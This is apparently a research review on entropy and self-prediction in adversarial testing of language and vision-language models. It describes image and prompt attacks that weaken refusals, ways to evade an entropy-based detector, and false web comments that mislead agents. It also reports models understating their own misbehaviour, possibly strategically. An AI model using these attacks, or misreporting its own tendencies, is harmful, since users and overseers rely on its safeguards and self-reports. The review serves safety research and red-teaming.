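If the two most likely next words have probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01, the gap between their natural log probabilities is 4.6. If the probabilities are 0.40 and 0.38, the gap is 0.05, and a very small change to the image could reverse their order, so that the rest of the reply continues from a different word.

Earlier entropy attacks altered the image to raise the entropy at every position of the reply. *Few Tokens Matter* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2025) raised it only at the roughly 20% of positions where it was already highest. The replies changed in meaning about as much as when the attack covered all positions.

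This result shows that an attack can ignore most positions, but not necessarily that high-entropy positions are better targets than others. An attack on a random fifth of the positions might also come close to the full attack, because all positions depend on the same altered image and a changed word early in a reply affects every later word. Comparing that attack with one on the highest-entropy fifth, using equally large image changes and equal computation, would show how much choosing positions by entropy helps.

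The harmful outputs are more worrying than the changes in meaning, but their reported frequency differs between versions of the paper. The December 2025 version reported that the attacks turned 35% to 49% of harmless outputs into harmful ones, and that 17% to 26% of outputs were harmful on models the attack had not used. The revised version, *High-Entropy Tokens as Multimodal Failure Points in Vision-Language Models*, reports an unsafe share of 20% to 31% "under the current pipeline". The full attack, which adds a reusable bank of vulnerable tokens, has a harmful rate of 30.2% to 38.6%. The revised abstract describes transfer to other models only as "non-trivial".

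Both versions give an overall success rate of 93% to 95% for the full attack. Most of its successes therefore did not produce harmful text, as expected from an objective that rewards uncertainty and has no term for harm.

Some evidence also suggests that high-entropy tokens are not the ones that depend most on the image. *Rethinking Token-Level Policy Optimization for Multimodal Chain-of-Thought* (2026) removed the image and measured how much the model's internal representation of each token changed. The representations of words for shapes and spatial relations changed more than those of high-entropy tokens, many of which introduced a check, a correction or a new step of analysis. An image attack on high-entropy tokens may work because several continuations are nearly tied there, even though the image influences those tokens less than others.

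### Images that maximize confusion

In *Adversarial Confusion Attack*, Hoscilowicz and Janicki (2026) tried entropy as the only objective. They altered a screenshot of the BBC homepage to maximize the entropy of the reply's first token, averaged over four small open models. One intended use is to stop AI agents from operating on a website by displaying such images there.

The experiment included two useful controls, the original screenshot and a version with random noise of the same maximum strength as the attack. The attack raised entropy to about five times the level of the higher control when it could change pixels without limit, and to 2.3 times that level when the changes were too small to see. Random noise barely changed the entropy, so these increases evidently came from the search and not from noise alone.

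The effect was much weaker on models outside the search. On an open model from a different family, the best average ratio was 1.65, and invisible changes raised entropy by only about 10%. Hoscilowicz and Janicki also asked seven closed models to describe altered images. With unlimited changes and the best setting, GPT-5.1, o3, GPT-4o and Amazon's Nova Pro described things unrelated to the image, such as a soccer match. Grok 4 refused and called the image a jailbreak, and the changes did not fool either Gemini model. Invisible changes had no effect on any of the seven.

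These results are weaker evidence about entropy than the white-box measurements are. When changes to the screenshot are unlimited, little of the original has to remain, and a model might also misdescribe plain noise. Hoscilowicz and Janicki report the noise control for entropy but not for the closed models' descriptions. The setting in which entropy transferred best to unfamiliar open models also fooled none of the closed ones, while a setting with weaker transfer fooled four.

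An attacker who wants believable errors should not push entropy as high as possible. In the white-box tests, the highest entropies typically came with a complete collapse into repetition, which anyone would notice. Confident descriptions of objects that were not in the image came with smaller increases in entropy. When the attack could alter only a small patch, about 8% of the image, the kind of failure was largely unrelated to the entropy level.

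### Entropy and refusals

Entropy is more directly connected to refusals. Suppose a model starts its reply to a harmful request with either "I", which leads to a refusal, or "To", which leads to an answer.

| Probability of "I" | Probability of "To" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.08 bits |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 bit |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.08 bits |

If the model almost always refuses, any prompt that raises the entropy also makes a refusal less likely, so an attacker can weaken the refusal without choosing the words of the answer. But the score stops being useful once an answer is as likely as a refusal, because a prompt that nearly always gets an answer has the same entropy as one that nearly always gets a refusal. With a real vocabulary, entropy can also rise because probability moves to meaningless tokens.

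He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Break the Brake, Not the Wheel*, applied entropy maximization to jailbreaks that don't aim for a particular output. Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2026), in *Overloading Large Vision-Language Models for Jailbreaking*, used entropy as a search score. They first compared simple harmful requests with more complex combinations of text and image. The complex ones got fewer refusals, and when Qwen2-VL still refused, its first token had higher entropy. They then built an attack that randomly varies the wording and layout of a complex prompt and keeps each version that raises the first token's entropy.

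Entropy and attack success rose together during the search, but most of the success came from the handmade design of the prompts. Without the search, random versions of the prompts succeeded 62.7% of the time on Qwen3-VL and between 80.9% and 88.5% on four other open models. The search raised the rate on Qwen3-VL to 74.5% and added 2 to 3.5 percentage points on the others. The full attack combines two prompts, one of which doesn't depend on the search, so these gains may understate how much the search improved the other prompt.

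The prompts also worked on closed models that weren't used in the search. On one of the two test sets, prompts optimized on Qwen2-VL succeeded on 82.8% of requests to GPT-4.1 mini and 76.6% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. A simpler version of the attack reached 54.2% and 57.8%, but it lacks the search and several other components, so the difference can't be attributed to entropy. A better test would select from the same number of versions using a different score, such as the probability of "I" as the first token. If that worked equally well, entropy would be just an indirect measure of how likely the model is to refuse.

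An attack can aim for any harmful reply instead of targeting a specific one or maximizing entropy. *Untargeted Jailbreak Attack* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that this approach achieves success rates above 80% on recent safety-trained models after 100 rounds of optimization, over 20% better than two leading gradient-guided attacks.

### Cause, precursor or branching point

High entropy and failure often occur together, but this doesn't show that one causes the other. *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring* (2026) examined where vision-language models begin to hallucinate. Over 70% of the tokens that mark a transition in the reasoning had high entropy, and hallucinations began overwhelmingly at such tokens. The paper concludes that high-entropy states trigger hallucinations. But high-entropy transitions can also lead to correct continuations, and there is little opportunity for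 a new error where only one continuation is plausible. Hallucinations could therefore cluster at high-entropy tokens even if the entropy didn't contribute to them. Testing the paper's conclusion would require comparing high-entropy transitions that led to errors with similar ones that didn't.

In *Furina*, Wu, Zhang and Gao (2026) found a similar association in jailbreaks. With stronger rewrites of harmful requests, attack success and entropy rose while internal safety signals fell. Because all three changed together, the rewriting may have weakened the safety signals directly and raised entropy as a side effect.

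In Ko and colleagues' experiment, high entropy itself cannot have caused the memorized text. They used greedy decoding, so dividing all the logits by two would raise the entropy at every position but leave the ranking of tokens, and therefore the reply, unchanged. The cause must be something in the model's internal state that changes which token ranks highest and also tends to produce high entropy. One possibility is that this state no longer represents the context accurately.

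When a model samples its tokens, higher entropy directly makes unlikely tokens appear more often. But this doesn't always lead to more harm. Beyer and colleagues found that harmful replies became rarer at high temperatures as the text became incoherent. *Boosting RL-Based Visual Reasoning with Selective Adversarial Entropy Intervention* (2025) even raises entropy during training, by altering images so that the model explores more ways of solving a problem. The method doesn't target the highest-entropy tokens of successful replies, since this might disrupt correct reasoning. That fits the idea that small changes at branching points can alter a reply, for better or worse.

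Better controls could separate these explanations. An attack that changes an input also disrupts it, and a matched random change shows how much of the effect comes from disruption alone. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) tests attacks that increase GPT-2's prediction error against controls with random tokens in the same positions the attack changed. Ko and colleagues' random prompts serve a similar purpose, and on base models they show that the search has an effect beyond making the prompt strange.

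It is still unclear whether entropy is what makes the optimized prompts effective. An experimenter could compare optimized and random prompts with the same entropy. If the optimized prompts extracted more memorized text, something other than entropy would have to explain the difference. One could also search for inputs that cause the same failure while the model's entropy is low. If these were just as easy to find, high entropy would be unnecessary. Other systems do fail when they are confident. KuK found confident errors in image classifiers, and KataGo lost games in which it had estimated its chance of winning at 99%.

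### Detecting attacks from changes in entropy

Defenders can also use entropy to detect attacks. Attacks that add an optimized string to the end of a request often raise the entropy of the model's predictions as it reads the prompt, even when they aim for a chosen output rather than uncertainty. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) describes a detector that looks for a lasting rise in entropy.

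Their detector takes the developer's fixed system prompt as an example of normal text. It computes the median entropy of that prompt's tokens, μ, and a measure of their spread, σ. For each token t of the user's message, it then updates a running total:

$$W_t=\max\!\left(0,\ W_{t-1}+\frac{H_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

The total starts at zero, and the detector raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 15. A single token whose entropy is five units of spread above the median adds only 5, and the total soon falls back if the following tokens are normal. Thirty tokens in a row that are each half a unit above the median add up to 15 and set off the alarm. The detector can then estimate where the added string begins from the last point at which the total was zero.

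A common alternative is perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the model. It catches strings of gibberish but often misses newer attacks that produce fluent text. To make the test difficult, Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose 1,012 harmless prompts with perplexities similar to those of fluent attacks and combined them with 1,012 attacks of five types. On Llama 2 7B, overall perplexity had an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than chance. The best method that measured perplexity within a short window reached 0.77, and the entropy detector reached 0.88.

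Keeping a running total seems to matter more than using entropy. When the detector accumulated the negative log-probability of each token instead, its AUROC rose to 0.918. For both signals, accumulating worked much better than looking for a single high value. The experiment is therefore good evidence that many optimized strings change the model's predictions over a long stretch of tokens, but entropy is not the best measure of that change here.

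The detector would also raise many false alarms if used alone. In a test where half the prompts were attacks, about a fifth of the prompts it flagged were harmless, even at the threshold that best balanced missed attacks and false alarms. The published figures imply that it caught roughly 84% of attacks and flagged about 22% of harmless prompts. At the same rates, if only 4% of prompts were attacks, 1,000 prompts would produce about 34 correct alarms and 210 false ones. Ordinary harmless prompts may cause fewer false alarms than the deliberately difficult ones in the test.

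Alshaalan and Rodrigues therefore also tested it as a first filter to decide which prompts to send to Llama Guard, a safety classifier that takes more compute to run. On 17,297 prompts, of which 4.2% were attacks, the filter avoided 17% to 22% of the calls to Llama Guard while maintaining detection quality.

A company can run this detector on its own models, but an outsider usually can't, because it needs the model's predictions for every token of the prompt. The detector covers only strings at the end of a user's message, not instructions hidden in web pages or other documents. It should catch prompts that maximize average entropy, like those of Ko and colleagues, especially easily. Other attackers could penalize high entropy in their search, much as Carlini and Wagner defeated a detector by optimizing against its uncertainty score. Alshaalan and Rodrigues acknowledge that attackers may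 try to keep the shift in entropy small.

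## Asking a model to predict its own behavior

Searches guided by a model's probabilities or entropy need access that many companies withhold. But anyone who can send a model a message can describe a situation and ask what the model would do. If the answers were accurate, a tester could ask about thousands of situations and run real tests only where the model predicts that it would misbehave or gives an uncertain answer. This would help most when tests are expensive, as with long tasks in which a model uses tools. Of two 2026 studies that measured the accuracy of such self-predictions, one found them correct up to 96% of the time, and the other found them nearly unrelated to behavior.

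### Predicting refusals

Gondil assembled 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, at five levels from clearly safe to clearly harmful. Each request came in three wordings, which makes about 900 predictions per model. The model first predicted whether it would refuse the request and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It then received the same request in a fresh conversation, and an automatic classifier labeled its reply as a refusal or compliance.

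| Share of wordings the model refused | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 93.8% | 98.8% | 96.4% | 68.7% |
| 20–40% | 75.0% | 77.8% | 66.0% | 55.6% |
| 60–80% | 75.0% | 78.8% | 69.1% | 66.7% |
| 80–100% | 100% | 96.5% | 95.8% | 98.9% |
| All requests | 93.0% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 80.0% |

The models were good at predicting their behavior on requests that they always refused or always answered, except that Llama predicted it would refuse nearly a third of the requests it consistently answered. Accuracy was much lower on requests that the models sometimes refused and sometimes answered, where good predictions would be most useful in a search for failures.

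Part of that drop is unavoidable. If a model refuses two of three wordings, a forecaster who always predicts refusal is right 67% of the time. GPT-5.2 and Llama did about as well as this rule on requests they refused in some wordings but not others. The Claude models did somewhat better, so their predictions may partly reflect the exact wording, but this rests on only about 100 predictions per model.

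Gondil also concludes that truly ambiguous requests are rare, because almost none had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. But with three wordings, the rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so the experiment could hardly have found any requests in that range.

Inconsistent refusals may be hard to predict because the decision comes late. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) examined a model's internal processing as it handled unsafe clinical requests. While the model was still reading, signs of safety concern appeared for 11 of the 14 harmful requests it refused, all six it answered, and none of 20 harmless ones. Signs of an explicit refusal mostly emerged only once the model was writing. The study included only 20 harmful requests, but it suggests that a model can register signs of danger in a request before its refusal is determined.

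The accuracy figures also depend on what counts as a refusal. Gondil counted partial refusals, in which a model declines one part of a request and helps with another. When only full refusals counted, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 56.8%, below Llama's 79.7%.

### What low confidence is worth

A searcher could use the confidence ratings to decide which predictions to check first. In Gondil's figures for GPT-5.2, 87% of predictions had top confidence and 10.2% of those were wrong, or 8.9% of all predictions. Since 11.1% of all predictions were wrong, about 80% of the errors came at top confidence. The remaining 20% were among the 13% of predictions with lower confidence.

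| Model | Predictions below top confidence | Share of all errors they contain | Their error rate | Compared with the model's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.8% | 66% | 13.4% | 1.9 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.6% | 66% | 19.5% | 4.5 times |
| GPT-5.2 | 13.0% | 20% | 17.1% | 1.5 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 20.9% | 6% | 6.0% | 0.3 times |

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, low confidence is a useful signal. Checking its 131 least confident predictions would find about 26 of its 39 errors, while a random 131 would contain about six. For GPT-5.2, checking 117 predictions would find about 20 errors, compared with 13 in a random sample. Llama's low-confidence predictions were right 94% of the time, and a tester who started with them would find fewer errors than one who chose at random. The tester wouldn't know this without having already tested the model.

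An error here is a wrong self-prediction, not necessarily a harmful answer. In 55 of GPT-5.2's 100 errors, the model refused a request it had predicted it would answer, which may annoy a user but isn't dangerous. Claude Sonnet 4's errors are more interesting to a tester because in 60 of 63 the model complied after predicting a refusal. But many of those requests were only borderline, and complying may have been fine. A search for wrong or doubtful predictions would also miss cases where the model correctly predicts that it will give a harmful answer.

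The harm levels in the test set predicted Claude Sonnet 4's errors better than its own confidence did. The "likely harmful" level, one below the top, contained a sixth of the requests and had an error rate of 20.7%, about three times the model's average. Those requests accounted for about 31 of the 63 errors, and the much larger borderline level for another 27. A tester could therefore have found about half the errors by checking one request in six, without asking the model how confident it was.

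Asking a model to predict its reply to a single request and reading the prediction takes about as much work as sending the request and reading the reply, so a tester might as well run the test.

### Is the answer about the model?

A correct self-prediction doesn't show that a model knows anything about itself. Most people who have used a chatbot could predict that it will refuse to explain how to build a bomb. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) separated knowledge of one model from knowledge of AI models in general.

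They used nine evaluations of behavior, including bias, lying under pressure and misuse of tools. Each consists of many conditions with a measured rate. In the test of sycophancy, for example, a condition is an exam subject, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. They tested 12 model entries: six small and mid-size models, and Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning. For each entry and evaluation, they compared predicted rates ŷ with measured rates y using the Pearson correlation:

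$$r=\frac{\sum_i(\hat y_i-\bar{\hat y})(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\hat y_i-\bar{\hat y})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i(y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

The bars show averages. The correlation is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the rates, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation ignores the overall level of the predictions, which matters little to a searcher, so a model that predicts every rate 20 points too low can still score 1. A model that gives the same answer for every condition does not rank the conditions, and Blandfort and Pawar scored it as zero.

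| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with behavior |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model about AI agents in general, from the same description | +0.16 |
| The model about itself, with the exact test items | +0.24 |
| The model about AI agents in general, with the exact test items | +0.28 |
| Other models about themselves, with the exact test items (averaged) | +0.35 |
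| Other models' measured behavior (averaged) | +0.53 |

Showing models the test items helped, but asking about "you" instead of "capable AI agents in general" did not. The generic question worked at least as well, and the difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is within the range of chance. A follow-up experiment also removed "you" from the description of the situation, in case it led models to imagine themselves there. The generic question still did as well as the one about the model itself.

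The +0.35 is partly due to averaging, since the mean of many answers has less random error than a single answer. A fairer test compares one model's answers with the behavior of each model in turn. With the exact items, a model's answers correlated at +0.27 with its own behavior and at +0.25 with the behavior of the other models. If models were reporting on themselves, the first correlation should be clearly higher than the second.

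Giving a model its own record didn't change this. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models their measured rates on other conditions, the correlation was +0.19. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached +0.28 from the same records. In another test, models predicted no better from their own records than from other models' records.

The larger models' self-reports were not detectably better either. They scored only 0.02 higher than the smaller models' on the four evaluations that allow a comparison, though the uncertainty is too wide to rule out a modest improvement.

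### When there is something to know

These results would mean little if all the models behaved alike, because a model would then have nothing particular to know about itself. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the behavior is specific to one model:

$$1-\left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

Here r_pool is the correlation between the model's rates and the average of the other models' rates. The ceiling c is the highest correlation a perfect forecaster could reach, given the random error in the measurements. If r_pool is 0.6 and c is 0.9, about 56% of the measurable variation is specific to the model.

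The specific share was only about 4% for accuracy on exam questions, where models mostly find the same subjects hard. It was about 97% in an evaluation where the model plays an airline's customer-service agent and a user presses it to break company policy. Other models' behavior didn't help predict the model's own there (−0.09), so self-knowledge would have been most valuable, but self-prediction with the exact items reached only +0.11. That figure may be low partly because the items show only the start of a long interaction and the rest is hard to foresee. It also comes from only seven conditions per model.

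To get the +0.53, someone first has to run the evaluation on several other models. That is realistic for a public test, but less so for a kind of failure that nobody has measured yet.

### Self-flattering answers

Models consistently gave more favorable answers about themselves than about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehavior, they estimated their own rates to be 15 percentage points lower, on average. The gap was 9 points when they could see the exact items. On exam questions, where a high rate is good, models rated themselves 7 points above the generic agent when they had only a description.

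The most extreme case was PropensityBench, which tests whether an agent under pressure will use a tool that its instructions forbid. Every model predicted in every condition that it would never do so, and the predictions were on average 42 points too low. For guiding a search, the uniformity is a bigger problem than the underestimation, because identical predictions can't show which conditions are more likely to produce failures.

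Explaining the test in more detail made some denials stronger. In one evaluation, a multiple-choice exam gives the most points for an option the model believes is wrong. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at first estimated it would choose that option 75% of the time. When the question described this as picking the wrong answer for points, its estimate fell to zero.

The generic question reduces the average bias but does not make individual estimates more accurate. With the exact items, the average bias was −2 points for the generic question and −9 for the question about the model itself, but the typical error was almost the same size (24 and 23 points, respectively). The generic question produced more estimates that were too high, which offset those that were too low.

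Another remedy is to ask the model which of two situations is more likely to make it misbehave, so that it never has to state an incriminating rate. When the model was given only a description, this raised the correlation from +0.04 to +0.22. A tester using self-prediction should probably ask for comparisons, though the improvement doesn't show that the answers are specific to the model being tested. Blandfort and Pawar couldn't fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting, in which a model knows how it would behave and says otherwise.

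### Why the two studies differ

Most of Gondil's requests were easy to predict. Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 treated only 32 to 38 of the 300 inconsistently. Gondil gives refusal rates of 0.3% for borderline requests and 57% for likely harmful ones. If a model with those rates also answered every milder request and refused every clearly harmful one, a fixed rule that predicts refusal for the two most harmful levels and compliance for the rest would be right about 93% of the time. That equals Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy and is about three points below Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The estimate is rough because refusal rates differ between models, but it shows that a predictor could score well on this test using only general knowledge of chatbots.

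Blandfort and Pawar's evaluations mostly lack such easy cases. Knowing that chatbots refuse to help with bombs is no use for predicting whether a model will abandon correct answers more often in law than in chemistry. A model can therefore score over 90% on Gondil's test and close to zero on theirs.

Gondil's experiment also had no control for how predictable refusals are in general. Gondil could have asked each model whether a typical AI assistant would refuse, or asked Claude to predict GPT-5.2's refusals. If those predictions had been as accurate as the models' predictions about themselves, the result would be evidence that refusals are predictable, but not that models have special insight into their own. The Claude models' small advantage on inconsistent requests is most worth retesting with such a control.

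### Privileged access

Researchers call information about a model privileged if the model itself can use it but an outside observer with the same evidence can't. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) devised the standard test in *Looking Inward*. They fine-tuned one model on examples of its own behavior and a second model on the same examples, then had both predict how the first would respond to new prompts. The models had to predict simple properties of a short reply, such as its second character or whether it would be an even number, without writing out any reasoning.

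Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own replies with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted them with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own replies with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. More training examples didn't close the gap. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o further to change its behavior, without giving it examples of predictions about the new behavior. Its self-predictions still matched the new behavior (35.4%) better than the old (21.7%).

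They suggest that the model internally works out the start of its reply and uses that to answer. This would explain why the advantage was limited to short replies. When predicting the length of their own replies or the tone of a film review they would write, the models did no better than guessing the most common answer.

More importantly for a search for failures, the advantage disappeared when the models had to predict whether Llama would change its answer because of a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%. Both were far above the 50% baseline, so the behavior was predictable.

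Later studies disagree about how widespread privileged access is:

- *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) controlled for how similar two models' predictions are, since a model resembles itself more than any other and could look introspective for that reason alone. It found no introspection about grammar and word prediction.
- *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers and each other's. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.
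- *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found the opposite for explanations. A model's explanation of its own behavior helped outsiders predict that behavior more than an explanation by another model did, even when the other model was stronger.

An explanation comes after the model has already responded, so the last result may say little about forecasts of untested behavior.

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested more directly whether a model's reports depend on its internal state. He recorded the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time when he added it at the best layer and strength. They did so before the concept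 had influenced any text from which they could have inferred it. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable". The ability also concerns the model's current state, whereas a searcher needs to know how the model would act in a situation that hasn't arisen.

### Training a model to predict itself

If models lack self-knowledge, developers could try to train them to have it. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behavior. The models learned to predict how much more readily they agree with a statement when agreement means saying "yes" than when it means saying "no". But the training also changed the behavior. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 72B's predictions correlated more strongly with its behavior before training (0.949) than with its behavior after training (0.851).

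The improvement also stayed close to what the training covered. In another experiment, Blandfort and Pawar used the kind of training that Binder and colleagues had introduced, and it raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting properties of a single reply from 45.8% to 73.6%. But the correlation for its self-reports about rates across many situations hardly changed, going from +0.18 to +0.19.

They suggest a reason, which they haven't tested. When a model processes one prompt, its activations already contain information about its reply, and training can connect that information to its prediction. But no single pass contains the rate at which the model misbehaves over hundreds of prompts, so training can only teach it to associate certain kinds of question with certain numbers. If they are right, self-prediction is weakest for the tendencies a tester can't check with one prompt.

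### Predicting weaknesses from other models

A tester can predict a model's behavior from that of similar models. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) predict how often a fixed set of 2,622 attack prompts will succeed against a new model. They send the model a small random sample of the prompts and convert each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They compare these lists with those from previously tested models to find the models it most resembles. They then make a prediction from those models' attack success rates and combine it with the new model's attack success rate on the sample.

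One test was to identify which quarter of 79 models was most susceptible to attack. The measure of success was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.25 for a random one. The combined method reached 0.94 with 50 prompts and 0.84 with 10. Harmless prompts worked about as well as harmful ones for locating a new model among the others.

However, the other models contributed little to the figure of 0.94. With 50 prompts, the combination gave 84% of the weight to the sample's success rate, which did almost as well alone. Other models were most useful when the tester could run very few prompts. With five prompts, resemblance to other models scored 0.67 and the sample's success rate scored 0.59. These scores come from a judge that looks for refusal phrases, but a language-model judge gave similar scores.

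The method needs only black-box access and doesn't depend on a model's honesty about itself. But it predicts how susceptible a model is overall, so it helps a company decide which of many models to examine first. The company still has to search for particular failures.

### Attacking the weak spots a model names

Self-prediction would help a search most if a model could identify its weak spots in advance and attacks on those spots succeeded unusually often. No published experiment appears to have tested whether this happens.

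The closest work is *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, 2026), which asked models to explain failed attacks. The targets were AI agents working in simulated businesses, and an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action. After each failure, a critic explained what had stopped the attack and an attacker wrote the next attempt. The same model served as target, critic and attacker, with the last two roles run either in separate sessions or in the target's own session.

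| Who explains the failure | Who writes the next attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Separate session | Separate session | 57.3% |
| Target's session | Separate session | 63.2% |
| Target's session | Target's session | 46.2% |

The target's own explanation helped by about six percentage points. The separate critic was the same model, so the gain must come from what the target's session contained, such as the tool results and its reasoning at the time. When Kang and colleagues removed the reasoning from that session, success fell by 6 to 17 points. The target's advantage was access to a record of an attack that someone had already run. A separate critic with the complete record might have done as well.

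Having the target also write the next attack was counterproductive. The target then refused to continue on 47.8% of tasks, compared with 13.9% when a separate session wrote the attacks. Refusals don't fully explain the drop in success rate. In one setup, GPT-5.1 refused only 3.6% of the time, but its success rate on direct attacks still fell from 85.5% to 60.6%, evidently because it proposed weaker attacks.

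Other studies have had models write attacks on themselves without first asking them where they are weak. Xu, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *An LLM can Fool Itself*, prompted a model to alter a text so that the same model would misclassify it. Perel (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Modern Large Language Models*, ran a small test of two older models and found that jailbreaks they wrote against themselves succeeded exactly as often as those they wrote against each other (35.6%), which gives no sign of an overall advantage from self-knowledge. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with their own descriptions of themselves, proposes training them to write inputs that make them break a stated rule. It presents this as an idea for future systems and reports no attack results.

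A tester could directly test this by asking a model to rank, say, 100 kinds of situation by how likely it is to fail in them, then attacking it in the top ten with a fixed number of tries. The tester would compare the results with those for ten kinds chosen at random, ten where the model expects AI agents in general to fail, and ten where other models expect to fail themselves. Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that the model's own list would beat the random one but not the other two. If so, a tester could ask the model where AI agents tend to fail instead of where it would fail, which would also avoid some of the flattery.

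## When the reported uncertainty is wrong, tampered with or strategic

Self-predictions often fail because a model lacks information about how it would behave, and they tend to make the model look better than it is. A model's reported uncertainty can also mislead a search if someone gives the model false information, if someone alters the model, or if the model can benefit from reporting more or less confidence than it has. These problems affect both token probabilities and stated confidence, though not equally.

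### False claims on web pages

Some companies sell fast decision models, which read a situation, choose from a list of options and give a probability for each, without writing out any reasoning. Browser agents use them to decide what to click. TypeSafe trains one of these models, Jev, specifically to return calibrated probabilities. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of Jev and similar models from OpenAI (Luna Decisions) and Microsoft (Decision-1) on web pages that contain false claims.

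Each of the 1,440 synthetic tasks shows the model some records, a comment from an outsider and two to four answer buttons. The user asks a question that takes a small calculation from the records, such as whether A is greater than B, so exactly one button is right. Every page has three versions, which differ only in the comment:

- **Clean.** The comment makes no claim about the answer.
- **False conclusion.** The comment gives a wrong answer and calls it verified.
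- **False interpretation.** The comment misstates what the records mean. If A is 2 and B is 3, it might claim that A stands for −2 and B for −3, which would make A the greater.

The table gives each model's accuracy, followed by its average confidence, meaning the probability of the button it chose.

| Model | Clean | False conclusion | False interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 94.8% / 93.0% | 36.8% / 83.4% | 36.6% / 76.0% |
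| Jev 1.14 | 96.5% / 95.4% | 80.5% / 86.5% | 27.2% / 79.9% |
| Luna Decisions | 79.0% / 76.6% | 33.8% / 79.4% | 45.0% / 54.8% |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | 93.6% / 90.4% | 43.0% / 89.3% | 40.4% / 79.0% |

On clean pages, all four models were very well calibrated, with an average calibration error (ECE) of 2.6%. With either kind of false claim, the average error rose to over 36%.

Good calibration on clean pages didn't carry over to pages with false comments because calibration depends on the inputs as well as the model. On clean pages, whatever makes a model favor a button usually makes that button right. A false comment breaks this connection. Confidence is the highest of the button probabilities, so a comment that moves probability to the wrong button also creates confidence in it. The effect of difficulty fits this account. False interpretations worked best on easy tasks, where the models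 reliably worked out what followed from the false premise, while false conclusions worked best on hard tasks, where the models were less able to find the answer themselves.

Calibration largely recovered when Li and colleagues told Jev 1.13 to ignore outside information, with a calibration error of 3.7% for false conclusions and 2.2% for false interpretations. But an agent that has to summarize a forum discussion can't ignore what outsiders wrote. Telling the models to weigh outside claims cautiously made false conclusions less effective but made false interpretations more effective on three of the four models.

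The published counts for Jev 1.13 also show what would happen to a tester who checks the least confident decisions first:

| Pages | Error rate, all decisions | Confidence below 0.8 | Confidence 0.8 or more | Confidence 0.95 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5.2% | 34.9% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| False conclusion | 63.2% | 41.5% | 75.3% | 95.9% |
| False interpretation | 63.4% | 44.2% | 83.7% | 90.6% |

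On clean pages, this tester would do very well, since the 189 decisions below 0.8 contain 66 of the 75 errors. On pages with false claims, the less confident decisions are wrong less often than the rest, so the tester would find errors faster by choosing at random. A user who accepts only decisions above a confidence threshold would also do worse by raising it. As with confidently wrong images, the failures are where a search guided by uncertainty would not look. But the pattern varies between models. With false conclusions on Jev 1.14 and false interpretations on Luna Decisions, more than half of the choices that the comment turned from right to wrong had a confidence below 0.8.

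False information can also make a model less confident. *Injecting Falsehoods* (2025) tested attacks in which someone between the user and the model inserts false information. The models became less accurate and more uncertain, as measured from log-probabilities, so their uncertainty could still have guided a search for failures. A tester can't assume that planted falsehoods will always shift confidence in the same direction.

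Some attackers lower confidence deliberately. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, used black-box searches that reword a question, add typos or attach extra words, and keep the changes that reduce the model's stated confidence. Average confidence fell by up to 30%, and most of the defenses they tried didn't help or made things worse. If the answer stays right, the lower confidence misleads the tester. But in many cases the answer changed too, so a drop in stated confidence can also help the tester find real errors.

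*Confidence Elicitation* (2025) uses stated confidence in this way to find small changes that make a model give a wrong answer. After each change, the attacker asks for the answer and the confidence, then compares the new confidence with the old to decide whether to keep the change. The method assumes an ideal model that is calibrated and always reports its confidence. If a model replied "90%" every time, its confidence would not help the attacker decide which changes to keep.

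### Backdoors that flatten a model's probabilities

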